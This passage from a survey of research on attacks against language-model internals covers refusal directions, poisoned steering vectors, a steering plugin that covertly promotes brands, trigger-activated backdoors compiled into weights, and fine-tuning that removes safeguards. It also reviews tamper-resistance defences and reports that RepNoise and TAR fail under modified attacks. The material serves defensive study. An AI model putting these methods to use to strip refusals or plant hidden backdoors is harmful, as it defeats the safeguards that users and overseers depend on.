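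Wollschläger and colleagues also found whole cones of directions in which every direction controlled refusal. If the basic directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone includes (3, 1) and (1, 2), because they are mixtures with positive amounts of each, but not (1, −1). Directions at right angles may not be independent, because removing one at an early layer can change how strongly the other appears later. Using a stricter test that took this into account, they still found more than one independent direction that controlled refusal.

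*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in different languages, describes work from 2025 that also revised what the directions mean. Zhao and others separated a harmfulness direction, found at the tokens of the request, from a refusal direction, found at the tokens that follow it. A jailbreak can therefore suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This might explain an apparent conflict in earlier results, since Zou and others had found that adversarial suffixes barely changed a representation of harmfulness. It also suggests that defenders might do better to monitor harmfulness than refusal.

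Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, for instance because a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. In a Gemma model, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4–0.6 (identical directions would score 1), and some pairs were almost at right angles.

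However, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it phrased the refusal. Removing the direction for safety refusals was more selective. The model largely stopped refusing harmful requests but still refused about 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal much more broadly.

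Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. Different kinds of refusal shared a core set of features and added others that affected subject or style. Adding a vector from any one category shifts the shared core, which would explain why such different directions have much the same effect.

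*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses the original method of subtracting averages, applying it to two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and checks the resulting direction by adding and removing it. One good direction may be enough for an attacker who wants harmful answers. Defence is harder, because a monitor that tracks only one direction could miss an attack that uses another.

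### Does a label that fits every attack help?

The obvious objection to this view is that a category containing every attack can't be used to distinguish between them. For example, it would group direct and indirect prompt injection together, although they need different responses. It would also be useless in an incident report to record only that an attack changed the model's representations, since that would be true of every attack.

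Supporters can concede this and leave the sorting to NIST or MITRE, because the view tells a defender where to look. This is useful only if it identifies particular places inside the model, and the experiments do identify some:

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Where the defender could look |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | An input image | Early and late layers, which resemble different images |
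| Feature collision, only the last layer retrained | A training image | The poisoned image's features, which don't match its label |
| Feature collision, all layers retrained | Training images | The target's features, which move during training |
| Latent backdoor | A teacher model's weights | The layer where the trigger takes effect |
| Adversarial suffix | A prompt | The refusal direction at the last token |

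These places differ a lot, and some of the evidence exists only during training, so a defender could not expect one monitor on a running model to catch every attack. The view is more useful as a reason to inspect representations at several stages than as a plan for inspecting them at only one.

A defender who inspects only one layer may miss an attack even if it is the right layer, because feature matching and latent backdoors both make one input's activations resemble those of a normal input. The defender might have to compare layers, check the activations against the input, or train the model so that small changes can't produce such a close match.

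### Four questions that divide the views

The views disagree partly about words, since each can describe the same attack in its own terms. Their practical advice differs more, and which advice is best depends on four questions that experiments can help to answer:

- **Can an attacker reach activations without breaching the host?** If not, ordinary computer security could take responsibility for the activation route. Attacks on shared caches suggest that a breach isn't always necessary, and files that users choose to load may offer an easier way in.
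- **Can developers protect the weights of a released model?** Anyone who can edit the weights has little need to tamper with activations. If developers could prevent such edits, the activation route would matter more and a separate class would be easier to justify.
- **Does training on disturbed activations make a model robust?** Two methods, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, try to defend a model by changing how it responds to harmful or disturbed internal states. If they also stopped attacks through prompts and weights, this would support treating representations as a common place to defend. If they stopped only attacks on activations, it would favour a separate class.
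- **Can monitoring detect an attack?** A monitor that worked for every route would make the attacker's route less important to the defender. If attackers can make hostile activations look normal, defenders will still depend on controlling access to the data, the weights and the running software.

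## Can an attacker reach the activations through files that users load?

An attacker can publish a hostile steering vector under a harmless label, such as "answers in Spanish". The attacker doesn't need access to a model's activations, because people who load the vector into their own models already have that access.

### How people share steering vectors

*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the earlier Trojan Activation Attack, which added malicious steering vectors to a model's activations to make it behave as the attacker chose. People now exchange steering vectors online, which gives an attacker a way to reach strangers' models.

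Aidakhmetov and colleagues list several ways people obtain or apply steering vectors. The program llama.cpp, which many people use to run language models on their own computers, has a built-in option for loading a steering vector. Hugging Face hosts ready-made vectors for open models such as Llama 3 and Mistral Large, and free Python libraries compute and apply new ones. Some users download only the pairs of example prompts and compute the vector themselves. The company Goodfire sells steering as an online service. All of this is still small in scale compared with the exchange of whole models.

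Loading a steering vector gives its publisher influence over the model's activations. A steering library attaches a hook to the model, a function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes. The hook receives the layer's activations, and the model continues with whatever the hook returns. A non-malicious hook returns the same activations plus αv. If the downloaded file contains only numbers, its publisher chooses v and usually recommends a value for α. If the file contains code, the publisher can replace the whole function.

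Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, audited eight open-source steering libraries, including the one in llama.cpp, and found three weaknesses:

- **Distribution:** None of the libraries checks a digital signature or a hash, so a user can't tell who made a file or whether someone has changed it.
- **Permissions:** All eight let a plugin (an add-on that applies steering) read and write the activations at any layer, and none limits the size of the change. Seven also give the plugin access to files on the computer.
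- **Monitoring:** None records what a plugin does to the activations or raises an alarm when a change looks unusual.

Four of the libraries can run code from a file as they load it. Yan and colleagues attribute this to pickle, a Python format that can rebuild almost any object, including one that runs commands. But their table shows that a library's file format doesn't reliably predict whether it will run code. One of the four libraries uses GGUF and JSON, which normally hold only data, while a library outside the four loads PyTorch files, which are often pickles, without running code.

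### Poisoning the example prompts

Aidakhmetov and colleagues attacked the example prompts that users compute a vector from. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a bundle containing the prompts, the vector, a recommended strength and a certificate that the vector comes from those prompts. A careful user recomputes the vector, reads the prompts and tries the vector on some harmless questions. The attacker wants the bundle to pass all three checks and still stop the model from refusing harmful requests.

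The attack replaces words with near-synonyms, such as "letter" with "message" or "short" with "concise". Each replacement slightly moves the activation for that prompt, and therefore the average. A program searched for replacements that turned the vector towards the direction that suppresses refusal. It did not change the instruction that defined the advertised trait, such as writing in lowercase. Each run changed about 120 tokens across 40 texts, or 4–6% of the tokens the program was free to change, and took about ten minutes on one data-centre GPU.

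The researchers tested the attack on two models from different families, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each, they poisoned the data for four traits: answering in Spanish, answering in French, writing in lowercase and using bold text. Across the eight combinations of model and trait, the poisoned vectors had attack success rates of 20–55% on harmful requests. Clean vectors of the same strength stayed below 11% in seven combinations and reached 25% in the eighth.

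The poisoned vectors also produced their advertised traits about as often as the clean ones did. Poisoning changed the share of harmless answers that showed the trait by at most 11 percentage points, and the largest changes were increases. The lowercase vector for Gemma would have failed the user's check even without poisoning, because the clean version produced lowercase only 14% of the time.

The certificate didn't help because the vector did come from the published prompts. Reading the prompts didn't help much either. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a safety auditor, flagged only 17 of the 960 poisoned texts. Eleven of those came from one prompt about explaining a refrigerator to a ten-year-old, in which the program had replaced "refrigerator" with words such as "bartender". An attacker could run the same audit first and remove anything it flagged.

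The attacker needs a copy of the model's weights to run the search, so the method works only on open models. The larger of the two models had 8 billion parameters, and bigger models may respond differently.

### How much corruption an average can absorb

Moving a small share of the samples can shift the average a lot if each one moves far enough. If a fraction ε of the samples each move by D, the average moves by εD, so moving 5% of the samples by D shifts the average by 0.05D.

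Suppose an untampered lowercase vector is (2, 0), where the second entry measures willingness to comply with harmful requests. An attacker moves 5% of the samples with the trait by (0, 20). This shifts the average of all samples with the trait by (0, 1), so the vector becomes (2, 1). It still produces lowercase text as strongly as before, but its cosine similarity to the harmful direction has risen from 0 to 0.45. In the experiments by Aidakhmetov and colleagues, this similarity rose from at most 0.10 to between 0.22 and 0.59.

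Swapping synonyms moves an activation only a little, so the attack changed many samples slightly rather than a few samples a lot. It allowed at most five replacements per text, so its 120 replacements must have affected at least 24 of the 40 texts. That is at least 60% of the samples, though only about 5% of the tokens changed. Other work on corrupted steering data counts samples, so the 60% figure is the comparable one.

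Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, studied three models and six traits, including power-seeking and survival instinct. They corrupted some of the 800 pairs of examples used to compute each steering vector. Corrupting up to 10–20% of the pairs mostly had little effect on steering, but corrupting more could change it dramatically.

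The effect depended on the kind of corruption. Random text did little harm. Swapping the labels of some pairs was worse, because each swapped pair pulls the vector backwards. If a share ε of typical pairs has swapped labels, the result is:

(1 − ε)v − εv = (1 − 2ε)v

Swapping 20% of the labels shortens the vector to 60% of its original length without changing its direction. Anderson and colleagues likewise found that swapped labels mainly shortened the vector, which a user could offset by increasing α.

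The most harmful corruption replaced some pairs with examples of a different trait. If that trait has the vector u, the result is (1 − ε)v + εu, which contains both. A user who checks only the advertised trait may not notice the second one. In a few tests on the two larger models, though, the corrupted vector failed to strengthen the injected trait.

Anderson and colleagues then replaced the ordinary average with robust averages, which are supposed to resist outliers. Lee and Valiant's method worked best. It uses the ordinary average to find the centre of the samples, gives less weight to samples far from it, and averages again. When random text or swapped labels corrupted up to 30% of the data, this method restored most of the steering effect.

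The method was unreliable when the injected trait resembled the intended one. In one test, the researchers added power-seeking examples to data for wealth-seeking. The robust average ended up closer to power-seeking than the ordinary average of the same data did, because the method treated genuine wealth-seeking examples as outliers. Three other robust methods generally did little better than an ordinary average, and enlarging the training set to about 8,000 pairs didn't solve the problem.

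None of these corruptions was designed to evade the robust average. The synonym attack would be a harder test, because it moves most of the samples slightly and may leave no outliers. Robust methods also generally assume that most of the data is uncorrupted.

### A safety plugin that promotes brands

Yan and colleagues built a plugin advertised as making a model refuse harmful requests more often. It does, but it also makes the model recommend a particular brand.

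The plugin contains two vectors, one for refusal and one for promotion, and a small controller that computes a number from the model's activations. If the number is above a threshold, as it is for a question about soft drinks, the plugin adds the promotional vector. Otherwise, it adds the refusal vector.

The researchers tested the plugin on five models with six brands. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests and how often its answers to neutral shopping questions mentioned the promoted brand.

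| Model | Refusals, no plugin | Refusals, with plugin | Brand mentions, no plugin | Brand mentions, with plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74% | 100% | 4–58% | 62–96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 98% | 9–49% | 89–100% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 100% | 4–47% | 76–87% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 98% | 9–60% | 67–84% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 92% | 96% | 11–53% | 69–87% |

Yan and colleagues give 97.8% as the highest attack success rate, for Coca-Cola on Llama-3.1-8B, although Nike reached 100% on the same model. They counted an answer as a success if it mentioned the brand at all, and the model mentioned Coca-Cola in 26.7% of its answers without the plugin. Most of the mentions were also positive, including 95.5% of the Coca-Cola mentions in this test.

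The controller is important because the refusal and promotional vectors interfere with each other. When the researchers added both at once, the model refused 56–68% of harmful requests, compared with 100% when the controller chose between them.

A user who tested this plugin on harmful requests would conclude that it made the model safer. The test would correctly measure refusal, but it would miss the harm, which is that the plugin promotes a soft drink.

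Yan and colleagues also propose a defence called Scrubbing, which suppresses unusual changes to activations while the model runs. They say it reduced the attack's success by 80%, but they don't describe how they measured this or try an adaptive attack, so the figure is weak evidence that Scrubbing would stop a determined attacker.

### Steering compiled into the weights

An attacker who can edit a model before others download it can build the steering into the weights, so that the attack no longer depends on the user's software. But a constant bias would act on every prompt, and a tester would soon notice that the model had stopped refusing.

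Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, made the steering depend on a trigger in the prompt. They edited a weight matrix W that multiplies an activation k inside a layer. The edited matrix W′ should meet two conditions, where z is a direction that encourages compliance:

- W′k = Wk for ordinary prompts
- W′k = Wk + αz for prompts with the trigger

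For example, suppose the third entry of k is always 0 for ordinary prompts but 1 when the trigger is present. The attacker can add αz to the third column of W. That column is multiplied by 0 for ordinary prompts, so the change has no effect until the trigger turns the steering on. In a real model, the unused part of k is usually a combination of entries. The researchers estimated these unused directions, called a null space, from the activations for ordinary prompts.

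The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on StrongREJECT, a standard set of such requests.

| Model | Original model, no trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 1.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.4% | 2.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9% | 6.3% | 45.7% |

The models kept at least 97% of their average score on three tests of general ability. The first condition hides the backdoor. When Yin and colleagues dropped it, the Llama 3 model complied with 63.7% of harmful requests even without the trigger and lost more than a third of its general ability.

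The backdoor wasn't perfectly hidden, because it also made the Llama 3 model more compliant without the trigger. On another set of requests, the backdoored model complied with 25.4% without the trigger, compared with 17.8% for the original. Three existing defences reduced the success rate with the trigger from 53.5% to between 10.6% and 14.5%. Two of them check the input, and the third adds a safety reminder to the prompt. Yin and colleagues say that stronger and adaptive defences still need testing.

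This attack starts with a steering vector but reaches the activations through the model's weights, so checking the file against the original developer's checksum would reveal it. Yin and colleagues recommend signing model files and controlling who can change them.

### Steering that weakens safety by accident

A vector can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, so a user who finds that a downloaded vector makes the model less safe can't conclude that its publisher is an attacker.

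In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) changed models' activations by adding vectors that pointed in random directions. In the conference version, this raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%, and vectors for harmless concepts, taken from a sparse autoencoder, were about as harmful as random ones. The first version reported a higher range of 2–27%, using vectors between 0.75 and 2 times the average length of an activation.

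The same research also shows that random vectors can be combined into a more general attack. The researchers took 20 random vectors that had each made a model answer one forbidden request, and combined them into one that greatly increased compliance with other requests.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied vectors that a developer might want to use. They used harmless data to compute one vector to reduce unnecessary refusals and another to make models answer in JSON, a structured data format. On Gemma-7B, the first vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the second raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

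The steered models were also easier to jailbreak. Programs that repeatedly rewrite a harmful prompt succeeded more than 80% of the time, and nearly 99% in some cases. The attacker in these tests could only send prompts and had no access to the steering. It isn't very surprising that a vector meant to reduce refusals also reduced refusals of harmful requests. The JSON vector is better evidence that steering can weaken safety by accident, because its purpose has nothing to do with safety.

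Xiong and colleagues suggest that both vectors act on the first few words of an answer. A refusal usually begins with a phrase such as "I can't", while JSON begins with a bracket. Once the model has started an answer in the requested format, it is more likely to continue than to refuse.

The trait that a vector steers towards can greatly affect how much it weakens safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), which covers six models, steering a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters towards "self-awareness" raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42%. Adding simple prompt attacks raised it to 80%. By contrast, most of the clean vectors in the poisoning experiments did little harm.

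Some vectors are harder to classify as attacks or accidents. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, then subtracted the original model's activations from the copy's on the same prompts. Adding the average difference to the original model produced harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested, including many unrelated to code. Someone might share such a vector as a programming aid without knowing that its training data was unsafe.

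The choice of defence should take into account whether a fault is accidental or deliberate. A filter that catches an accidental fault once will probably keep catching it, because the fault doesn't change in response to the filter, but an attacker can study the filter and look for a vector that passes.

### What would stop a hostile steering file

| Defence | What it can stop | What can still get through |
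|---|---|---|
| Signing | Impostors, and changes made after publication | A file that its own publisher poisoned |
| Data-only file formats | Code hidden in a file | Harmful numbers |
| Limits on layer and size | Unusually large vectors and changes to unexpected layers | Poisoned vectors of normal size at the usual layers |
| Robust averaging | Some corrupted data, if the user computes the vector | Ready-made vectors, and data about similar traits |
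| Checking or removing the refusal direction | Most of the effect of poisoned example prompts | Brand promotion, and perhaps vectors that use other directions |
| Safety tests after loading | Vectors that openly weaken refusal | Triggers, and harms that the tests don't cover |

In these studies, only a check on a vector's direction has faced an attack designed to get round it.

Signing and data-only formats come from ordinary computer security, and steering libraries could adopt both. A data-only format should also block the brand plugin in its present form, because loading the plugin's file installs the rule that switches between its vectors. Neither defence would stop the synonym attack, because its file contains exactly the numbers its publisher intended.

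Limits on vector size wouldn't stop that attack either. In seven of the eight combinations, the poisoned vector was between 0.96 and 1.20 times as long as the clean one. A size limit would be more useful against accidents like those in *The Rogue Scalpel*, where the vectors were very large. Limits on layers have a similar weakness, because attackers and honest users often want the same layers. Yan and colleagues found that their plugin worked best between half and four-fifths of the way through a model, and Aidakhmetov and colleagues chose layers where ordinary steering was reliable.

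A more specific defence is to remove the refusal direction from the vector before using it. This is the same calculation as ablation, but the user applies it once to the downloaded vector instead of to every activation. For example, if the second entry is the refusal direction, (2, 1) becomes (2, 0). Aidakhmetov and colleagues found that this removed about 82% of the increase in attack success, on average, and that the vectors still produced the advertised traits. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* takes a similar approach to accidental damage. It reports that the damage comes from a part of the vector that contributes little to the intended effect, and uses optimisation to remove that part.

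A user could instead reject any vector that points too much in the harmful direction. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this check with an adaptive attack whose synonym search had to keep the cosine similarity to that direction below a limit. With a limit of 0.10, the attack success rate was 5.7%, compared with 55% for the unrestricted attack and 4.3% for the clean vector. This is a good result, but it covers only the lowercase vector on Llama. The attack also targeted only one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues have found several independent directions that control refusal, so an attacker might pass the check by aiming at a different one.

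A user can test the model after loading the vector without any theory about directions. Even a short test could expose a vector like those in the poisoning experiments. If a vector made the model comply with 20% of harmful requests, and the results were independent, the model would have about a 1% chance (0.8^20) of refusing 20 such requests in a row. The user should also run the same requests without the vector, since the model may already comply with some of them. The results from Xiong and colleagues suggest adding jailbreak attempts, because direct requests can understate the damage.

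The test still has to include the behaviour the attacker wants. To find the brand promotion, a user would have to ask shopping questions and compare the answers with the unsteered model's. To find a backdoor like the one by Yin and colleagues, a tester would normally need the trigger. Without it, the altered Llama 3 model's compliance rate on StrongREJECT requests was less than one percentage point higher than the original's.

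## Can the weights of a released model be protected against editing?

If a developer has published a chat model's weights, people who want it to answer forbidden requests can download and edit the model instead of tampering with a running copy. The main defences so far make some edits to these open-weight models harder, but none has prevented editing altogether.

### What someone with the weights can do

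Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. It uses a loss L, a number that is low when the model gives the answers the trainer wants. At each step, the software moves the weights θ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L shows how strongly each weight affects the loss, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

In the earlier one-layer example, h = Wx, the model refuses the prompt x = (2, 1) because the first entry of h exceeds 1. An attacker fine-tunes the model on this prompt to minimise half the square of that entry. One gradient step with η = 0.15 changes the first row of W from (1, 0) to (0.4, −0.3). The first entry of h becomes 0.4 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.5, so the model answers. The attacker only had to supply an example and a goal, because the gradient determined which weights to change.

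An attacker can also edit the weights directly, without training. They can prune weights, or change them to remove the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains why a developer can do little to stop people editing a model's weights after release. Access rules don't work when anyone can download the weights, and the developer can't recall the copies or filter the inputs and outputs of a model on someone else's computer.

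Some companies keep the weights private but let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers. Customers choose the training examples and perhaps a few settings, but they can't edit individual weights. The company can screen the examples and test the resulting model. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that customers can still remove safeguards this way and may be difficult to monitor.

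Fine-tuning can remove safeguards quickly because safety training, such as training a model to refuse, mostly changes what the model does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and others, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" to a model's existing abilities. Further training can soon revive an ability that seemed to have gone. If a developer could remove the knowledge, an attacker would have to teach it to the model again.

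Even effective protection would only raise the cost of an attack, since someone with enough money could train a dangerous model from scratch. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim about a model would have to specify the attacker's tools and budget.

### Representation noising

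Representation noising, or RepNoise, tries to remove information about harmful content from a model's activations before release. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, trained a model to minimise this sum:

L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

The first term keeps the model good at predicting harmless text. L_noise measures how much the activations for harmful text differ from random noise, so reducing it makes those activations less informative. L_harmful is the model's error on harmful answers, and the minus sign makes training increase this error. The constants α and β set the importance of the last two terms.

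The noise term is the new part. Without it, training mostly changes the last layers, so the earlier layers still contain the information and an attacker can quickly restore the harmful answers.

The researchers attacked Llama-2-7B-chat by fine-tuning it on harmful questions and answers. A classifier then scored its answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Defence | Before the attack | 1,000 examples, lowest learning rate | 10,000 examples, highest learning rate |
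|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Additional safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

RepNoise cost the model only about one percentage point on a test of general knowledge, and the model could still learn harmless tasks.

The protection depended on changing the early layers. When the researchers froze the first ten layers while applying RepNoise, the attacked model scored 0.72–0.73, so the defence had no effect. Freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference to the protection. However, freezing only the last layer raised the score to 0.67 in one of the attacks with 10,000 examples, which is hard to reconcile with this pattern.

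Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that higher learning rates and more data can defeat RepNoise. It also failed when the attacker's harmful questions came from a different dataset.

### Simulating the attack during training

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, trains a model against simulated attackers. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, look for weights θ that minimise:

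λ₁ · (average of L_TR(attack(θ)) over many attacks) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after an attacker fine-tunes them, and L_TR is low if the attack fails. The second term preserves the model's performance on ordinary text and keeps its residual stream close to what it was before this training. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two aims.

To protect against the recovery of hazardous knowledge, the researchers first disrupted the model's activations on hazardous text. They then ran 750 rounds of training. In each round, a program fine-tuned the model for 64 steps as an attacker would, measured how well the attack had worked, and adjusted the original weights to make such attacks less successful. Working out exactly how each original weight affects the result of 64 steps would take a lot of computation, so the program treated the attack as adding a fixed amount to the weights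 and applied the adjustment calculated for the attacked model directly to the original.

The choice of L_TR mattered a lot. Training to maximise the attacker's error made that error rise sharply in the first few steps, but it then fell again. Rewarding the model for being uncertain, meaning that it spread its probability evenly over the possible next tokens, worked better. Simulated attackers then failed throughout their 64 steps.

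The researchers tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which by default lasted 500 steps. The table shows average accuracy on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. Guessing would score 25%. RMU is one of the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues attacked.

| Subject | Original model | RMU, before attacks | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks |
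|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR reduced accuracy on other subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average, which is a high price for a general-purpose model.

TAR also did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against ordinary Llama. (The TAR figure comes from the paper's table; its text gives 61.7%.) One possible reason is that teaching a model to comply takes fewer examples than teaching it a subject.

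Another way to protect refusals, which Qi and others argued for in an earlier paper, is to make safety training affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. If a refusal depends mostly on an opening such as "I can't", an attacker needs to change only that opening. A developer could train the model on answers that begin to comply and then turn into a refusal. This might make the refusal harder to remove, but the weights would still contain the forbidden information, so an attacker could train the model to finish the answer.

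### Repeating the attacks

Qi and colleagues tested the published RepNoise and TAR models again and found that small changes to the attacks could defeat both.

One change was to shuffle the training examples. The original RepNoise tests always used the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different orders. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful runs made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an attacked model with no defence.

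They did the same with three of the original attacks on TAR, two of which had reportedly failed completely. In the best of five runs, each attack recovered more than 60% accuracy on hazardous biology. Che and colleagues' best tampering attack had recovered only 36% from a TAR model, so a model can look well protected until someone tries a different attack.

Attackers care about their best attempt, because they can discard the failures. If an attack works one time in five, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries five times has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

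The attacks also worked more consistently with a widely used Hugging Face training program than with the code from the original tests.

Qi and colleagues also found why some attacks on TAR failed. The gradients were extremely large in the first few steps, which probably changed the weights drastically and damaged the model. When they increased the learning rate more gradually at the start and reduced it later, most of the damage disappeared and the attack became reliable. TAR's protection therefore seems to have depended partly on attackers using a poor learning rate schedule.

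How researchers report results can hide such failures. According to Qi and colleagues, the TAR paper originally claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and tested 28 attacks. Twenty of these used the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and LoRA largely broke the defence. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two restore it to 70%. The average is only about 28%, although an attacker needs just one of the two successful attacks to reach 70%. The later version of the paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps and acknowledges that the defence is less reliable against methods like LoRA.

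### Was the knowledge ever gone?

Qi and colleagues propose a useful test of whether a defence has removed knowledge from a model. If it has, training the model on data without that knowledge shouldn't bring it back.

Both defences failed this test. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples largely restored its tendency and ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model largely recovered its accuracy on hazardous biology after fine-tuning on biology text that the defence was supposed to let it retain.

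Testers could bypass the protection on an early version of the TAR model without fine-tuning it. The model scored close to 25% on hazardous biology questions, about the level of guessing, when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. It scored above 45% when they put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the full answers. The next version fixed this problem but refused too many harmless biology questions.

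Despite these results, the defences may still protect against accidental damage or make some attacks harder, but they are better described as suppressing knowledge than as removing it.

### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can avoid this problem by never training the model on the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out text related to biological threats.

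Their strong filter removed any document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in the final stage. Many of these documents were harmless, so a weaker version added a small classifier in the final stage to restore flagged documents it classified as safe, which reduced the share removed in that stage to about 5%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

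To measure the missing knowledge, the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original hazardous-biology questions. They also used a version in which the model assigned a probability to each answer separately, without seeing the options together.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, which took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. The filtered models resisted these attacks much better than models with defences added after training. They say attackers can consistently undo earlier defences in several hundred steps or fewer.

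The filtered models also passed the test that RepNoise and TAR failed. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't increase their knowledge of hazardous biology. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

Filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues included the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

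An attack on the filtered models' activations was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions but failed when the models had to judge each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the attack helped the models guess better from the options instead of restoring any knowledge of biology.

They also tried teaching models false information about hazardous biology, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This worked no better than filtering alone and often increased the filtered models' scores.

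Even the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the original biology test, so these experiments provide little evidence about much more capable models, which might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering is also better suited to specialised knowledge than to behaviour such as insulting people, which a model could probably learn from a few examples.

### How rescaling can change the result

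Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-tested this resistance in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and question how much of it comes from the missing knowledge. The team, whose lead researcher also led the work on RepNoise, rescaled the weights in a way that leaves a model's answers unchanged but affects how fast it learns.

Attention multiplies queries by keys. If someone makes every query four times as large and every key four times as small, the products stay the same. In the simplest case, a model's output depends on the product of two weights, a and b. A small training step changes that product by approximately:

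−ηg(a² + b²)

Here g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product. If a = b = 1, the term in brackets is 2. If a = 4 and b = 1/4, the product is still 1, but the term in brackets is about 16, so the same step changes the product about eight times as much.

The researchers fine-tuned the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* for 293 steps, repeating each attack three times. Training accuracy is the score on the attacker's examples, and held-out accuracy is the score on new questions.

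| Model | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling closed the whole gap in training accuracy and more than half of the gap in held-out accuracy. The last row is also a problem for anyone relying on such tests, because rescaling made the unfiltered model look about as resistant as the filtered one without removing any knowledge.

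Rosati and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their claim that the original resistance results are artifacts of how the weights were scaled. The rescaled filtered model still scored six points lower than the unfiltered one on new questions, and the attacks ran for far fewer than the 10,000 steps used in the original tests. The attacks also used plain gradient descent, and other training methods may respond differently to rescaling.

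A model can contain no information about a task and still learn it in one training step. Suppose the model's output is aX and the correct answer is X, which is either 1 or −1. With a = 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. For the loss ½(a − 1)², the gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1 and makes every answer correct. Removing knowledge from a model therefore doesn't guarantee that an attacker will need a long time to restore it.

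### The state of these defences in 2026

Filtering combined with circuit breaking has some of the best results so far, although it failed against the combined attack. Some newer methods are designed to control how quickly a model can learn harmful material. Rosati and colleagues cite two of their own studies of this approach, but the guarantees apply only under specific assumptions about the attack.

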